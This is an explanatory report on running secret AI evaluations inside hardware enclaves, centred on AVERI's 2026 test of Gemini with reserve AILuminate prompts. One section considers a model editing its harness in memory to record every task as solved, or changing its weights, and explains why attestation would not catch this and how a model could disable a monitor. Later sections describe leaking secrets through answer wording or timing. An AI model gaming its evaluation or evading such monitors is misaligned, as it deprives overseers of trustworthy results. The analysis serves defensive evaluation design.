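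The program arrives as a container and runs on a stripped-down operating system that Google supplies. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview*, this system disables remote login and runs a single container. The system's files sit on a read-only part of the disk, and the kernel checks them against a hash in the measured startup options. The system encrypts the writable part with keys generated at each start. Unlike ordinary systems, it never moves data from memory to disk to free up space, so a configuration mistake is less likely to leave secrets behind.

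A component called the launcher downloads the container and measures both the container and its settings before running it. The measurement identifies the container regardless of its name or where it came from. An operator can point the launcher at a different container, but the measurement will change.

According to Google's register documentation, this measurement is stored in a virtual TPM, a software imitation of a security chip. Software attests to the virtual TPM's measurements, while hardware attests to TDX's own registers. The virtual TPM's firmware measurement also excludes the complete firmware file so that routine updates don't disrupt attestation, whereas TDX measures the firmware itself. Trask and colleagues do not state which set of registers the evaluators relied on, which matters because the virtual TPM is part of Google's infrastructure.

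The launcher sends the signed measurements and the log to an attestation service, which checks them and returns a signed token. The token lists facts about the machine in readable form, such as the processor type and the container's hash, so the data owners don't have to read raw register values. According to Google Cloud, anyone can verify the signature on a token from Google's service with a public key, or offline with a root certificate. Customers using TDX can choose between Google's attestation service and one that Intel runs. The pilot used Google's, so Google was vouching for a machine in its own data centre.

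Confidential Space controls access to data by controlling decryption keys. Each data owner encrypts its data, stores the key in a key management service, and writes a policy stating which facts a token must contain. To read the data, the container presents its token to the service. If the token satisfies the policy, the service releases the key and the container decrypts the data inside the enclave. The operator can copy the encrypted files but can't get the key without a valid token.

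Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* lists the facts that an owner's policy can require. The most important is the exact hash of the container. The policy should also require that the operator has not overridden the container's startup command or settings, because the same program can behave quite differently under different ones. For the GPU, the policy should require that confidential mode is fully on, because NVIDIA also offers a developer mode that runs programs in the same way but turns the security protections off.

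The policy also has to exclude the debug version of Google's operating system. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space images* explains that this version is for testing with harmless data and gives the operator root access, or complete control of the machine. In the spring of 2025, Google hired the security firm NCC Group to test Confidential Space on TDX. In *Confidential Space Security Assessment*, Pey, Gazdag and Costa (2025) reported no major vulnerabilities after 34 person-days of work, which did not cover TDX itself. But they warned that an owner could easily forget to exclude the debug version. An operator could then run the approved container on it, take the container's token and use the token to access the data.

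### Would a tampering model halt the machine?

The mechanisms that Trask and colleagues describe would not halt the machine if a model tried to change its weights, its sandbox (the restricted environment it runs in) or its harness (the program that gives it tasks and records the results). They speculate that, in tests of much more capable models, "the enclave hash would no longer match attestation" after such an attempt and the machine would halt immediately. This was not a concern in the pilot, where the model only answered prompts, but it could matter in a cybersecurity test that lets a model run commands.

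The registers hold measurements of software taken when the machine loads it. Google's security overview states that the system measures code after reading it from disk and never reads it from disk again. *SoK*, a survey of confidential machines in public clouds (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), likewise describes attestation as a check on a workload's initial state. If a model found a bug that let it edit the harness in memory so that the harness recorded every task as solved, the registers would not change. If the evaluator requested a new attestation a minute later, it would have a valid signature and the right nonce but would still describe the original harness. The nonce guarantees that the report is recent, but the report's measurements date from when the machine started.

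TDX shuts an enclave down when software outside it overwrites its memory. But when a model running inside the enclave changes that memory, the processor treats the change like any other write by the enclave, encrypting it with the enclave's key and setting the ownership bit. The processor can hardly block such writes, since a running program constantly changes its own memory. Cheng and colleagues note that TDX does not guarantee that a program inside the enclave follows its intended sequence of instructions, and that the enclave's owner must add that protection separately.

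The disk is somewhat better protected. The kernel checks the read-only system files while the machine is running, so a model could not replace one of them on disk without being detected. But this check does not cover programs already in memory or files in the area where the container can write.

The weights need a separate check because they were not part of the measured operating system in the pilot. Google streamed them into the enclave while the model server was starting up. Duddu and He's system hashes the weights and signs the result, which would show an evaluator which model had loaded. It calculates the hash once at startup and reuses it for every answer, so it would not detect later changes to the weights.

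Engineers could build something closer to what Trask and colleagues imagine. Software can extend some TDX registers after startup, and Eisoldt and colleagues mention that a monitoring program can use the last of these to record events while the machine is running. Such a program could hash the weights and the harness every few minutes and extend the register if either had changed. The model could not erase that record, because no software in the enclave can return a register to an earlier value. But a model that had taken control of the operating system could disable the monitor before changing the weights or the harness.

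In NCC Group's assessment, Pey and colleagues found that most processes in the Confidential Space machine ran as root and without sandboxing. A root process that escaped from the container would immediately have full control of the machine. They rated this a low risk because each machine runs only one container, which already has access to the private data. That rating is sensible if the concern is an outsider stealing data, but it offers little reassurance if the suspected attacker is the model inside the container. The pilot used Intel's version of the technology. AMD's version can divide an enclave into privilege levels, which might keep a monitor out of the model's reach.

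Even if a register did change, the machine would keep running, because attestation only produces evidence that someone has to request and act on. Confidential Space renews its tokens periodically, and Google's documentation warns that a long-running machine can fail renewal if its operating system is out of date. A failed renewal can stop the machine from obtaining more keys, but it does not remove the weights and prompts already in memory. To halt a tampering model, the parties would need a separate program that keeps requesting fresh measurements and switches the enclave off when one is wrong.

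## How two parties who distrust each other share one enclave

An enclave protects its user from the company that operates the machine, but it doesn't protect two users from each other. If Google DeepMind and AVERI put their secrets into the same enclave, the software inside can read both sets, because the processor decrypts memory for any program running there. Whether the weights and prompts stay secret depends on how that software handles them. Trask and colleagues explain the double-blind test by starting with a simpler case, in which two people share an enclave and each hides only a number.

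### Two millionaires and one program

In the millionaires' problem, a standard puzzle in cryptography, two rich people want to know which of them has more money without revealing their bank balances. Cryptographers can solve it with mathematics alone, but an enclave makes it easy. One millionaire starts an enclave with a short open-source program that accepts a balance from each of them, names the richer one, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the program and check the enclave's signed hash to confirm that the enclave is running that program. Then they send their balances.

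Neither party has to trust the other, because both have read all the code that will handle their balances. The party that started the enclave has no advantage, because changing the program would change its hash.

The shutdown at the end is important because even a correct answer reveals something. The poorer millionaire learns that the other has at least as much as he does. If he could rerun the program with invented balances, he could halve the remaining range each time and find any balance up to a billion dollars, to the nearest dollar, within 30 runs. Encryption would not prevent this even working perfectly, so the two have to agree on how often the program will run as well as on what it does.

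### Approving code without reading all of it

In a model test, each side may want to hide its code as well as its data, whereas the parties in the millionaires' problem hide only data. The owner's inference code can contain trade secrets, and the evaluator may not want to reveal how it grades. Attestation can't show either side what the other's hidden code does, because a hash only identifies a program.

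Trask and colleagues' solution relies on how programs are structured. A program consists of functions, named pieces of code that each do one job, and most functions call smaller ones. In a language model, the function that produces the next token calls functions for each layer, and these call functions that multiply and add large arrays of numbers. If the owner writes its model entirely with a public library such as PyTorch or JAX, the smallest functions are open source, and the trade secret is in how the owner combines them.

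These libraries also separate functions that only calculate from functions that communicate over a network, so the two parties can agree on an allowlist of functions that hidden code may call. They leave out any function that could send data out of the enclave or write it somewhere from which it would leave. The owner gives the evaluator a copy of its code with the secret parts redacted, and a program called syft-restrict checks that those parts call only functions on the list. Since none of the permitted functions can reach the network, no combination of them can either, and the evaluator can approve code it has not fully read. The evaluator can redact its grading code in the same way.

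In a toy version, the allowlist contains three functions: multiply, add and threshold, which returns 1 if a number is above a cutoff and 0 otherwise. The owner redacts one layer of its model. This layer multiplies its first input by 2 and its second by −1, adds the results, and returns 1 if the sum is above 3. For the inputs 4 and 3 the sum is 5, so the layer returns 1. The owner keeps the multipliers and the cutoff secret, so the evaluator learns only that a hidden layer takes two numbers, returns a single number, and calls three permitted functions. The table compares this layer with one that also contains a network call.

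| | Ordinary layer | Layer with a network call |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Multiplies, adds and applies the cutoff | Does the same, then sends both inputs to a web address |
| Functions it calls | multiply, add, threshold | multiply, add, threshold, send |
| Functions not on the allowlist | None | send |
| Result of the check | Passes | Refused |

Both layers return the same answers, so the evaluator could not tell them apart by testing the model. The checker can reject the second layer without information about either layer's purpose.

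Real code is harder to check. A program in Python, the language PySyft uses, can build a function's name while running, so a checker that only searched the text for forbidden names would miss some calls. The checker would have to refuse any call whose target it could not determine in advance. Hidden code could also define its own function called "add" that does something else, and some functions that appear only to load data can run instructions contained in that data. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes an attack on an AI provider that ran its models in enclaves. The intruder used such a feature in open-source software for serving models. Trask and colleagues explain what syft-restrict guarantees, but not how it handles these cases.

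The method also requires the owner to express its whole model in functions the evaluator can inspect, which Google did not manage to do for Gemini.

### The seven steps in PySyft

PySyft handles the exchange. OpenMined describes its basic principle as sending code to where the data is and receiving only the results. Usually one organisation holds private data and a researcher sends code to it. In a double-blind test, both organisations hold something private, and they bring it together in the enclave. Trask and colleagues divide the procedure into seven steps, which describe a general design rather than what happened in the August pilot.

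First, the model owner gathers its weights and inference code, the evaluator gathers its prompts and grading code, and the two agree to work together.

One of them then launches the enclave on a cloud service and pays for it. The enclave starts with a suitable operating system and drivers, plus the PySyft container. According to Trask and colleagues, the host's only special power is to switch the enclave off. Doing so reveals nothing, but if the host is also the model owner and can somehow tell that a test is going badly, it could stop the test before the evaluator gets a result, then blame a technical fault. The evaluator would at least know that the test had been cut short, and could report how many runs started as well as how many finished.

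In the third step, each party opens a Python session on its own computer and uses PySyft to request the enclave's signed hash. This attestation covers PySyft but not the code the parties upload later, so PySyft has to extend the guarantee to that code by refusing to run any of it unless both parties have approved it. The syft-restrict check also has to run inside the enclave, as part of the attested software. If the owner ran the check on its own machine, the evaluator would have to trust that the owner had not changed the code afterwards.

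The fourth step is optional. Each party can supply a mock, a fake version of its model or benchmark in the same format as the real one. One practical problem OpenMined says it had to solve was how one organisation can write software to run on another's private material without seeing that material. With a mock benchmark, the model owner could check that its code reads the columns correctly, even though the questions are invented. A mock model might return random text in the right format, which would be enough for the evaluator to find the errors in its grading code. If the model takes and returns text through a standard interface, the model owner can name the interface instead of supplying a mock.

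In the 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, both sides supplied mocks of their private material. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues write in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the mocks were entirely fabricated, and that a researcher from either organisation could use them to develop a test without access to the other's material. The researcher submitted the finished code with policies on how and when the code could use the private material.

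Next, both parties upload their code and private material to the enclave. The 2024 trial was safer in this respect because the parties approved the code before transferring the model and dataset. In the newer procedure, the weights and prompts are already in the enclave while the two sides review each other's code. If the review fails, each side depends on PySyft and the enclave to have kept its material secret. An evaluator with especially dangerous prompts could reasonably insist on the older order.

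In the sixth step, each party reviews the other's code. The enclave sends it with the redacted parts blanked out, along with syft-restrict's attestation that those parts use only permitted functions. People at each organisation read the rest and approve or reject the code. In 2024 nothing was redacted, and the evaluator's researcher could see the model's whole architecture. That did no harm with GPT-2, whose architecture is public, but the partners recognised that a company would want to hide its model's architecture in a real test.

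Reading code is slow and doesn't always work. In the 2024 trial, creating and approving the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the material, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The trial was tiny and involved no real secrets, so a serious review would take much longer. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are still the main bottleneck, ahead of computing speed.

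Miller describes four volunteer reviews since March 2026, including one of his own, of a commercial service that offered encrypted conversations with models in enclaves. All the code was public, but all four reviews missed a flaw that could have let an insider read the answers. In another case, a group conducting repeated reviews noticed an unprotected control months before attackers used it, but missed the two other weaknesses that made the attack possible. These were complicated services facing the open internet, and the code for a single test should be simpler. But the allowlist covers only the redacted parts, so the evaluator relies on its own staff to spot problems in everything else.

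In the last step, the enclave runs the code that both parties have approved and releases the results. When the parties submit the code, they choose whether one or both of them will get the results. In 2024, only the researcher who had started the test received them. The enclave then shut down and deleted whatever was left in it. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), it also produced certificates proving that it had run only the code that Anthropic and the UK institute had approved.

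### Secrets in the results

An allowlist without network functions stops hidden code from opening its own connection, but the code could still encode a secret in the results, which leave the enclave. Trask and colleagues exclude functions that write data to a place from which it would leave, but every useful function returns a value, and the value a hidden function returns can end up in the results.

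The argument for the allowlist works because "cannot reach the network" is a property that carries over from the parts to the whole. "Does not reveal a secret" isn't like this. The three harmless functions in the toy example are enough to copy a secret number out one digit at a time. Suppose that a weight is 0.8125 and the hidden code may return only ones and zeros. It checks whether the number is at least one half, returns 1 if so and 0 if not, doubles the number, and subtracts the digit it has just returned. Then it repeats the process:

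| Number | At least one half? | Digit returned | Next number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8125 | Yes | 1 | 0.625 |
| 0.625 | Yes | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | No | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 1 | 0 |

The digits 1101 stand for 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/16, or 0.8125. The code has revealed the exact weight using only multiplication, addition and a threshold. Trask and colleagues say that an evaluator's hidden code should use only functions that do not leak the owner's intellectual property, but no list of functions can prevent a leak that comes from how the code combines them.

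OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies*, written for an earlier version of PySyft, distinguishes guarantees about a computation's inputs from guarantees about its outputs. The allowlist argument mainly covers the inputs. To protect the outputs, the parties must also limit what the results can contain and who can read them.

The simplest way to protect the weights is to keep the evaluator's code away from them. Grading code needs only the model's answers, so the enclave can run it as a separate program that receives only text. But an evaluator that wants to study a model's internal activity needs code that can access the model's internals, and the owner then has to worry about what that code returns.

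The size of the results also limits the damage. As an illustration, take a test with 1,000 answers of 300 tokens each, and suppose the model picks every token from a vocabulary of 131,072, or 2¹⁷. It takes 17 bits to specify one token, so the answers can carry at most

1,000 × 300 × 17 = 5.1 million bits

however cleverly the code encodes them. The 80 gigabytes of memory on the pilot's GPU can hold up to 640 billion bits of weights. Even if hidden code used every token of every answer to smuggle out weights, the evaluator would need about 125,000 such tests to copy a model that filled the memory. The answers would also be gibberish, or at least useless as answers.

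A smaller model would take fewer tests, about 12,500 if the weights filled only 8 gigabytes. An owner may also have secrets much smaller than the weights. The number of layers in a model and the size of each might fit into a few hundred bits, as might the wording of a short hidden instruction. The bound makes it very hard to steal the whole model through the results, but it doesn't protect everything the owner might want to hide.

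An enclave that releases only aggregate figures can leak far less information. Ten scores, each a whole number from 0 to 100, can carry at most 10 × log₂(101), or about 67 bits. This is a good reason to prefer Trask and colleagues' general design, in which the evaluator receives only such figures, whenever automatic grading is accurate enough.

None of this shows that an evaluator's prompts are safe if the owner receives the output. With the same vocabulary, 1,000 prompts of 50 tokens each contain at most 850,000 bits, so the 1,000 answers could hold the entire test six times over. The owner's inference code also has to read every prompt to answer it, so the enclave can't keep that code away from the prompts as it can keep grading code away from the weights. The hidden code could leak prompts through answers that look normal. If it chose between two equally natural words at 200 places in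 an answer, it could hide 200 bits, so about five answers could carry a whole prompt.

This makes it critical who receives the answers in the last step. If both parties received them, the test would protect the weights quite well but would hardly protect the prompts. In the pilot, AVERI decrypted the answers itself, so any message hidden in them would have reached AVERI and not Google. Some of that message could still reach Google through the evaluator's report, especially if the report quoted answers. An evaluator worried about this can describe the failures in its own words.

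### Timing

Hidden code can also send information through the time it takes to run, and running time can reveal information even when no one intends it to. For example, a model might produce 20 tokens when it refuses a request and 300 when it answers in full. An operator that saw how long the GPU worked on each prompt could guess which ones the model had refused, without being able to read the prompts or answers. Gu and colleagues found that an operator can follow the progress of commands to the GPU, which suggests that such measurements may be possible.

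A dishonest owner could leak much more by hiding code in the model that pauses after each token. The code could create the pauses by doing extra multiplication, which uses only permitted functions. If the operator could distinguish eight lengths of pause, each pause would carry 3 bits, and a 300-token answer would carry 900 bits. That is enough to reveal a 50-token prompt, which contains at most 850 bits. These numbers are again illustrative, and they assume perfect measurement of one prompt at a time. Ordinary variation in running time and processing many prompts together would both reduce the rate.

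The signal is useful only if someone outside the enclave can measure it and pass it to the model's owner. In the 2024 trial, the enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so a company trying this with its model would have had to get detailed timings from Microsoft's machines. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the hardware. Using another company's cloud would make the trick harder, but Google would then have to send its weights there.

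Timing also poses a risk to the owner when a model runs on many GPUs. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the pattern of communication between the GPUs could reveal proprietary information about the system. The pilot did not face this risk because it used a single GPU, but larger models will need several.

Someone would have to write code deliberately to hide prompts in the wording of answers or in added pauses. Google would have had to sabotage a test it had volunteered for, risking a great deal if it was found out, to obtain a few prompts of little value. An accidental leak would more likely come from a forgotten line of code that logs each request or reports errors to a company server, which an allowlist would catch. An allowlist protects much better against carelessness than against deliberate cheating, and Trask and colleagues are right to count carelessness as a serious problem.

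### Deflection and other ways to confine hidden code

Researchers had worked on hidden code in enclaves before the pilot. *Practical and Efficient in-Enclave Verification of Privacy Compliance*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, gives the example of a drug company that wants to run a secret algorithm on a hospital's patient records. The hospital needs to know that the algorithm won't leak the records, but the company won't show the code. Their system, Deflection, first places a small public program in the enclave. Both sides can read this program and check its attestation. The company then sends in its secret algorithm, and the public program runs it only if it passes inspection.

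This is close to the idea behind syft-restrict, but Deflection checks the machine instructions that the processor will execute, so it doesn't depend on function names. The company has to prepare its program with a special compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions and inserts a short test before every instruction that writes to memory. The test stops the program if the address is outside the enclave. The hospital doesn't need to trust the compiler, because the public program checks that all the tests are there.

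The secret program could still bypass the tests, so Deflection also forbids it from altering its own instructions while running, overwriting the checker's data, or jumping past a test to the instruction after it. Syft-restrict would need an equivalent of each rule, because finding only permitted functions in the code is not much use if the code can replace one of them later.

Deflection also restricts the results, which an allowlist does not do. The public program encrypts every outgoing message and pads it to a fixed length, so an observer can't learn anything from its size. It can also cap how much information goes back to the owner of the secret code, and Liu and colleagues give 8 bits as an example. Eight bits can distinguish 256 values, enough for one whole-number percentage. An 8-bit limit would be far too small for answers a person has to read, but a double-blind test with automatic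 grading could work with a limit not much higher.

Deflection also has some protection against timing leaks. Each time the operating system interrupts an enclave, an attacker gets another chance to measure what the enclave is doing, so the program counts the interruptions and stops if there are too many. Liu and colleagues suggest that a later version could also blur the processing time. They acknowledge that Deflection can't eliminate all covert channels, which are ways of signalling through something that isn't supposed to carry messages.

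With all its protections on, Deflection slowed programs by about 20% on average, or about 10% without the timing defences. The code that loads and checks the secret program is about 1,300 lines long, which one person could read carefully. This is an advantage over trusting a library as large as PyTorch, but the count excludes the code that Deflection borrows. With that included, the researchers put the trusted software at roughly 67,000 lines.

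Google could not have used Deflection for Gemini without changing it. The researchers built it for an older kind of Intel enclave with 128 or 256 megabytes of protected memory, and tested it on tasks such as comparing genetic sequences and calculating credit scores. It checks instructions for an ordinary processor, but most of a language model's computation runs on a GPU. It also protects only the owner of the data from the owner of the code, whereas in a double-blind test each side needs protection from the other.

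Another approach is to confine hidden code while it runs, on the assumption that it will leak data if it can. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024) does this for a model owner who wants to train a secret model on other people's data. Its system, CITADEL++, puts the owner's code in sandboxes inside encrypted virtual machines, and separate trusted software controls what data goes in and out. The paper points out that the standard tools for running containers in such machines are built on the assumption that the code inside will not break confidentiality. *Cabin* (2024) uses the privilege levels on AMD's chips to isolate an untrusted program from the operating system in the same enclave, but its design relies on that operating system being trustworthy and does not cover timing and similar leaks.

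A clear advantage of a sandbox for a company like Google is that nobody has to read the hidden code or rewrite it in open-source functions. The evaluator could instead inspect the sandbox and confirm that its only exit leads to a program that encrypts the answers for the evaluator. The evaluator would still have to trust the software that enforces the sandbox, and outsiders could still observe the timing of the answers.

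## What was run, and what was published

The pilot did not fully confine Google's code in any of these ways. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on prompts from MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it on its own prompts, according to OpenMined. Both evaluators tested whether the model would produce harmful material. The work took place in July and August 2026, according to MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*, which draws on a report by AVERI's Carly Tryens. The partners have described AVERI's test in some detail and Singapore's in a sentence or two, but they have not published the results of either.

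### AILuminate and its reserve prompts

AILuminate tests a chatbot with requests that a responsible system should refuse or handle with care. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which covers 12 categories of hazard. Five involve physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Another five are intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate and privacy. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice (on health, law, money or elections), count as hazards only in some settings, so a tester can leave them out.

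Each test item is a single prompt with a single answer. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks directly for something harmful. Others imitate a user who knows a little about safety training and adds a misleading excuse, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Under the grading rules, a model may describe a crime or a weapon but may not enable, encourage or endorse the crime or the weapon's use. For example, an answer can explain what nerve gas does but can't help someone make it.

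MLCommons bought the prompts from three suppliers and divided them at random between the practice set and the secret official set, with 1,000 prompts per hazard in each. It has published 1,200 practice prompts, a tenth of that set, and developers can request the rest. It also holds reserve prompts, which it can rotate into the official set or use to check for overfitting. If a model does much better on the old official prompts than on fresh ones, its developer has probably tuned it to the old ones.

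The wider reason for keeping a reserve is that benchmarks become less useful over time (MLCommons, 2026). BenchRisk, a framework for rating benchmarks, gave 26 of them a median longevity score of 5 out of 100. AILuminate scored 75, but MLCommons still expects it to degrade. MLCommons plans to retire prompts when statistics show that they no longer distinguish safer models from less safe ones, for instance because nearly every model passes.

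The official prompts are also not fully secret. Thousands of requests for weapons and self-harm advice would normally trigger a company's abuse detection, so MLCommons makes agreements with providers that allow it to send them. A company whose model has been tested this way has therefore had the prompts on its own machines. Putting those prompts in an enclave afterwards would have achieved little, so AVERI needed the reserve set. If the enclave worked, AVERI can use the reserve prompts again, because a model has processed them without any AI company reading them.

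AVERI used only some of AILuminate's prompts, and Trask and colleagues do not say how many. The topics they name are chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. These fall under five of AILuminate's 12 categories, since it counts hacking as a nonviolent crime, but the wording does not rule out other categories.

Trask and colleagues write that the prompts came from AIRR 1.0, named after MLCommons' AI Risk and Reliability working group, but elsewhere they describe the hazards and grading criteria of AIRR 1.4. AVERI may have used the older prompts and graded the answers by the newer criteria, but Trask and colleagues don't say so. Readers therefore can't tell which definition of a harmful answer the graders used.

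Google staff helped develop the benchmark. Five of the people who wrote the AILuminate paper list Google or Google DeepMind as their affiliation, including one of its three chairs. Some people at Google therefore knew much more about the test's design than the published list of categories reveals, though they did not necessarily see the reserve prompts, which MLCommons kept from most of its own working groups.

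### How AVERI's test ran

The enclave was one a3-highgpu-1g instance, a Google Cloud virtual machine with an Intel TDX processor and a single 80-gigabyte H100 GPU. It ran PySyft 0.10 and Google's libraries for running Gemini, along with NVIDIA's Attestation SDK, which checks the GPU's signed report. MINT Research calls it Google's enclave, but Trask and colleagues do not state who launched it or paid for it.

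According to MINT Research, the parties approved the code before the weights and prompts entered the enclave. The 2024 trial used the same order, but the seven-step design does not. Google then streamed the weights in, uncompressed, as its model server started up. The GPU had 80 gigabytes of memory. If each weight took two bytes, a common format, and all the weights were held on the GPU, the model had fewer than 40 billion parameters, and probably well under that, because running the model also takes GPU memory.

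AVERI encrypted its prompts before sending them. Inside the enclave, the model server received them in readable form through a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on the same machine that does not use the network. The program at the other end of the socket was presumably PySyft, though Trask and colleagues do not say so explicitly. The answers left the enclave encrypted. AVERI then decrypted them, and its own staff graded them.

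AILuminate normally grades answers with an ensemble of models, and people check a small share of the results. MLCommons keeps secret which models it uses and how it combines their outputs, because a company that had the grader could use it as a filter and get a perfect score for a system that isn't perfectly safe. Running the grader inside the enclave would have meant bringing in a third party's secret software as well. Human grading avoided this problem, and Ghosh and colleagues consider it the most accurate method, but it is slow. At one minute per answer, one person would need 200 hours to grade a full official set.

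### A confidential report and no score

AVERI gave Google a confidential report that MINT Research describes as qualitative, with some small-scale quantitative results. Neither AVERI nor Google has published a score. In their announcement, Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical account for "our methodology and findings", but that account contains no findings about how Gemini answered.

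By contrast, MLCommons published graded reports on 13 systems when AILuminate 1.0 came out. The grade depends on two numbers:

score = violating answers ÷ all answers × 100%

ratio = score ÷ reference score

MLCommons takes the two safest models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights, and uses the worse of their two results as the reference score. A model is graded Excellent if its own score is no more than 0.1%. The other grades depend on the ratio of the model's score to the reference score. The table gives an invented example in which the reference models give violating answers to 2% of the 12,000 official prompts.

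| Violating answers | Score | Ratio to reference | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08% | 0.04 | Excellent |
| 100 | 0.83% | 0.42 | Very Good |
| 240 | 2.00% | 1.00 | Good |
| 400 | 3.33% | 1.67 | Fair |
| 800 | 6.67% | 3.33 | Poor |

AVERI could not have placed its own count directly on this scale. MLCommons tuned its automatic grader to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so it wrongly flags many harmless ones. These false flags matter less when the same grader also inflates the reference score. But if people had graded Gemini and the automatic grader had graded the reference models, Gemini would have looked safer than it was. The reserve prompts also had no reference score, since no model had ever answered them.

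These are good reasons not to publish an AILuminate grade, but they don't explain why AVERI couldn't publish the number of violating answers and the number of prompts. Those numbers would have revealed almost nothing about the prompts themselves, so the need to keep the prompts secret doesn't explain it either. Trask and colleagues give no reason. The sample may have been too small to be worth reporting, or confidentiality may have been a condition of the test.

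The choice fits AVERI's stated aims. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that is "more action-oriented than usual" and is not quite trying to be an auditor. He wanted its audit pilots to take an idea "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100". The August pilot did this for the evaluation method, but the public learned nothing about the model's safety.

### Singapore's test

Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model on a private set of prompts meant to elicit harmful content in Singapore's context. The published accounts don't include the number of prompts, the languages, the hazard categories, the grading method or the results. The experimental part of the technical account covers only AVERI's test, so it is unclear whether the institute used exactly the same machine and software as AVERI.

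A country has a clear reason to want its own prompts. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that AILuminate's prompts, though written by an international team, use American English and follow American cultural norms, without regional adaptation. A grader following those norms might see no harm in a remark that would inflame tensions between communities in Singapore. The institute's prompts could catch such cases, but outsiders can't check whether they did.

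### A small model from 2025

According to MINT Research, Google released the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on July 22, 2025, and called it the fastest and cheapest model in the 2.5 family. The model was about a year old when AVERI tested it. By then, Google had released a newer model in the same line, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) has results for that model from March.

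Trask and colleagues do not say which version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite they tested. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* covers a preview from June 17, 2025, and its *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Sep 2025)* covers another release from September 25. Epoch AI let the June preview use up to 16,000 reasoning tokens, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. The partners have not disclosed whether reasoning was on in the pilot. The version and the reasoning setting could each change how often the model refuses, so a later tester could not repeat the evaluation exactly even with the same prompts.

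The pilot ran Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on an NVIDIA GPU, which was also unusual for a Gemini model. Google trained the model on its own chips, called TPUs, according to the *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card*. It therefore needed inference code that worked on the GPU.

The partners called the model "frontier-class", which is generous for a small, cheap model that already had a successor. But its weights were a real trade secret, which the pilot needed more than it needed a powerful model. The choice of a small model matters more for judging whether the setup can scale, because a model that fits on one GPU avoids the hardest engineering problem.

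### The 2024 trial

The trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute followed the same basic plan, using public material in place of Anthropic's own models and the institute's confidential tests.

| | 2024 trial | AVERI's test in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, proprietary |
| Test material | Five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset | AILuminate reserve prompts, secret; number undisclosed |
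| Cloud | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
| Processor | AMD, with its SEV-SNP memory encryption | Intel, with TDX |
| GPU | NVIDIA H100 | NVIDIA H100 |
| Attestation services | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google, with NVIDIA's kit for the GPU |
| Model code open to the evaluator | All of it | Part of it |
| Who got the output | The researcher who started the test | AVERI |
| Time reported | 28 minutes 3 seconds | None |

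The earlier trial needed a lot of setup for its size. Trask and colleagues (2024) describe three connected systems. Anthropic and the institute each kept their material on a PySyft server in their own cluster of at least two machines, and the enclave ran separately on Azure. Both organisations had to change their firewall rules so that the other systems could connect, which security staff are usually reluctant to do. OpenMined lists avoiding such changes among the practical problems it has had to solve.

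The 2024 arrangement was stronger in one respect, because the companies that checked the attestation, Microsoft and NVIDIA, had no model or benchmark in the test. The 2026 pilot was otherwise a much more serious trial because, unlike in 2024, both sides had something to lose.

Trask and colleagues mention that MLCommons had also used Confidential Space before, to evaluate encrypted medical-imaging models through its MedPerf platform. The partners' claim to a world first therefore depends on the kind of model evaluated, which their wording specifies.

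### Slow people and fast chips

Trask and colleagues put the enclave's computing overhead at under 5%. They took this figure from a 2023 post by NVIDIA, which sells the chips, and report no measurement of Gemini inside the enclave. The figure is plausible for a test like this one because the H100 works on unencrypted data in its own memory. Encryption slows it only when data enters or leaves. The weights enter once, at the start, and a prompt of a few hundred words is only a few kilobytes.

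Even a much larger slowdown would hardly have mattered in 2024, when the transfers and computing took only about 4% of the total time. If encryption had slowed both by 5%, it would have added about three seconds.

Trask and colleagues are very likely right that legal agreements and code review are the main bottleneck, but they cite the 2024 trial for this and give no hours or staff numbers for the new pilot. The 2024 team planned to assess how long each organisation took to collect its internal approvals but published no figure. OpenMined thanks Google's security, legal and engineering staff for their work on the Gemini pilot, and approval from three departments of a large company usually takes more than half an hour.

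The bottleneck they name also does not cover the one job the partners gave up on, which was rebuilding Gemini from open-source parts so that AVERI could check all of its code. Better contracts would not have reduced the engineering work this required.

People on the 2024 call wanted something like the padlock that browsers show for a secure website, which users can rely on without reading certificates. Two years later, Trask and colleagues still describe this as the long-run goal. Some of the work could become routine, since an evaluator that had approved PySyft and Google's operating system once could reuse that decision for the next test, and standard contracts could replace negotiated ones. New inference code would still need a fresh review each time, and the padlock would justify trust only if someone competent had done that review.

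### Models too large for one GPU

The leading models are growing beyond a trillion parameters, according to Trask and colleagues. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up 2,000 gigabytes, which would fill 25 GPUs like the one in the pilot and leave no memory to run the model. Testing such a model in an enclave therefore requires many GPUs and usually several machines.

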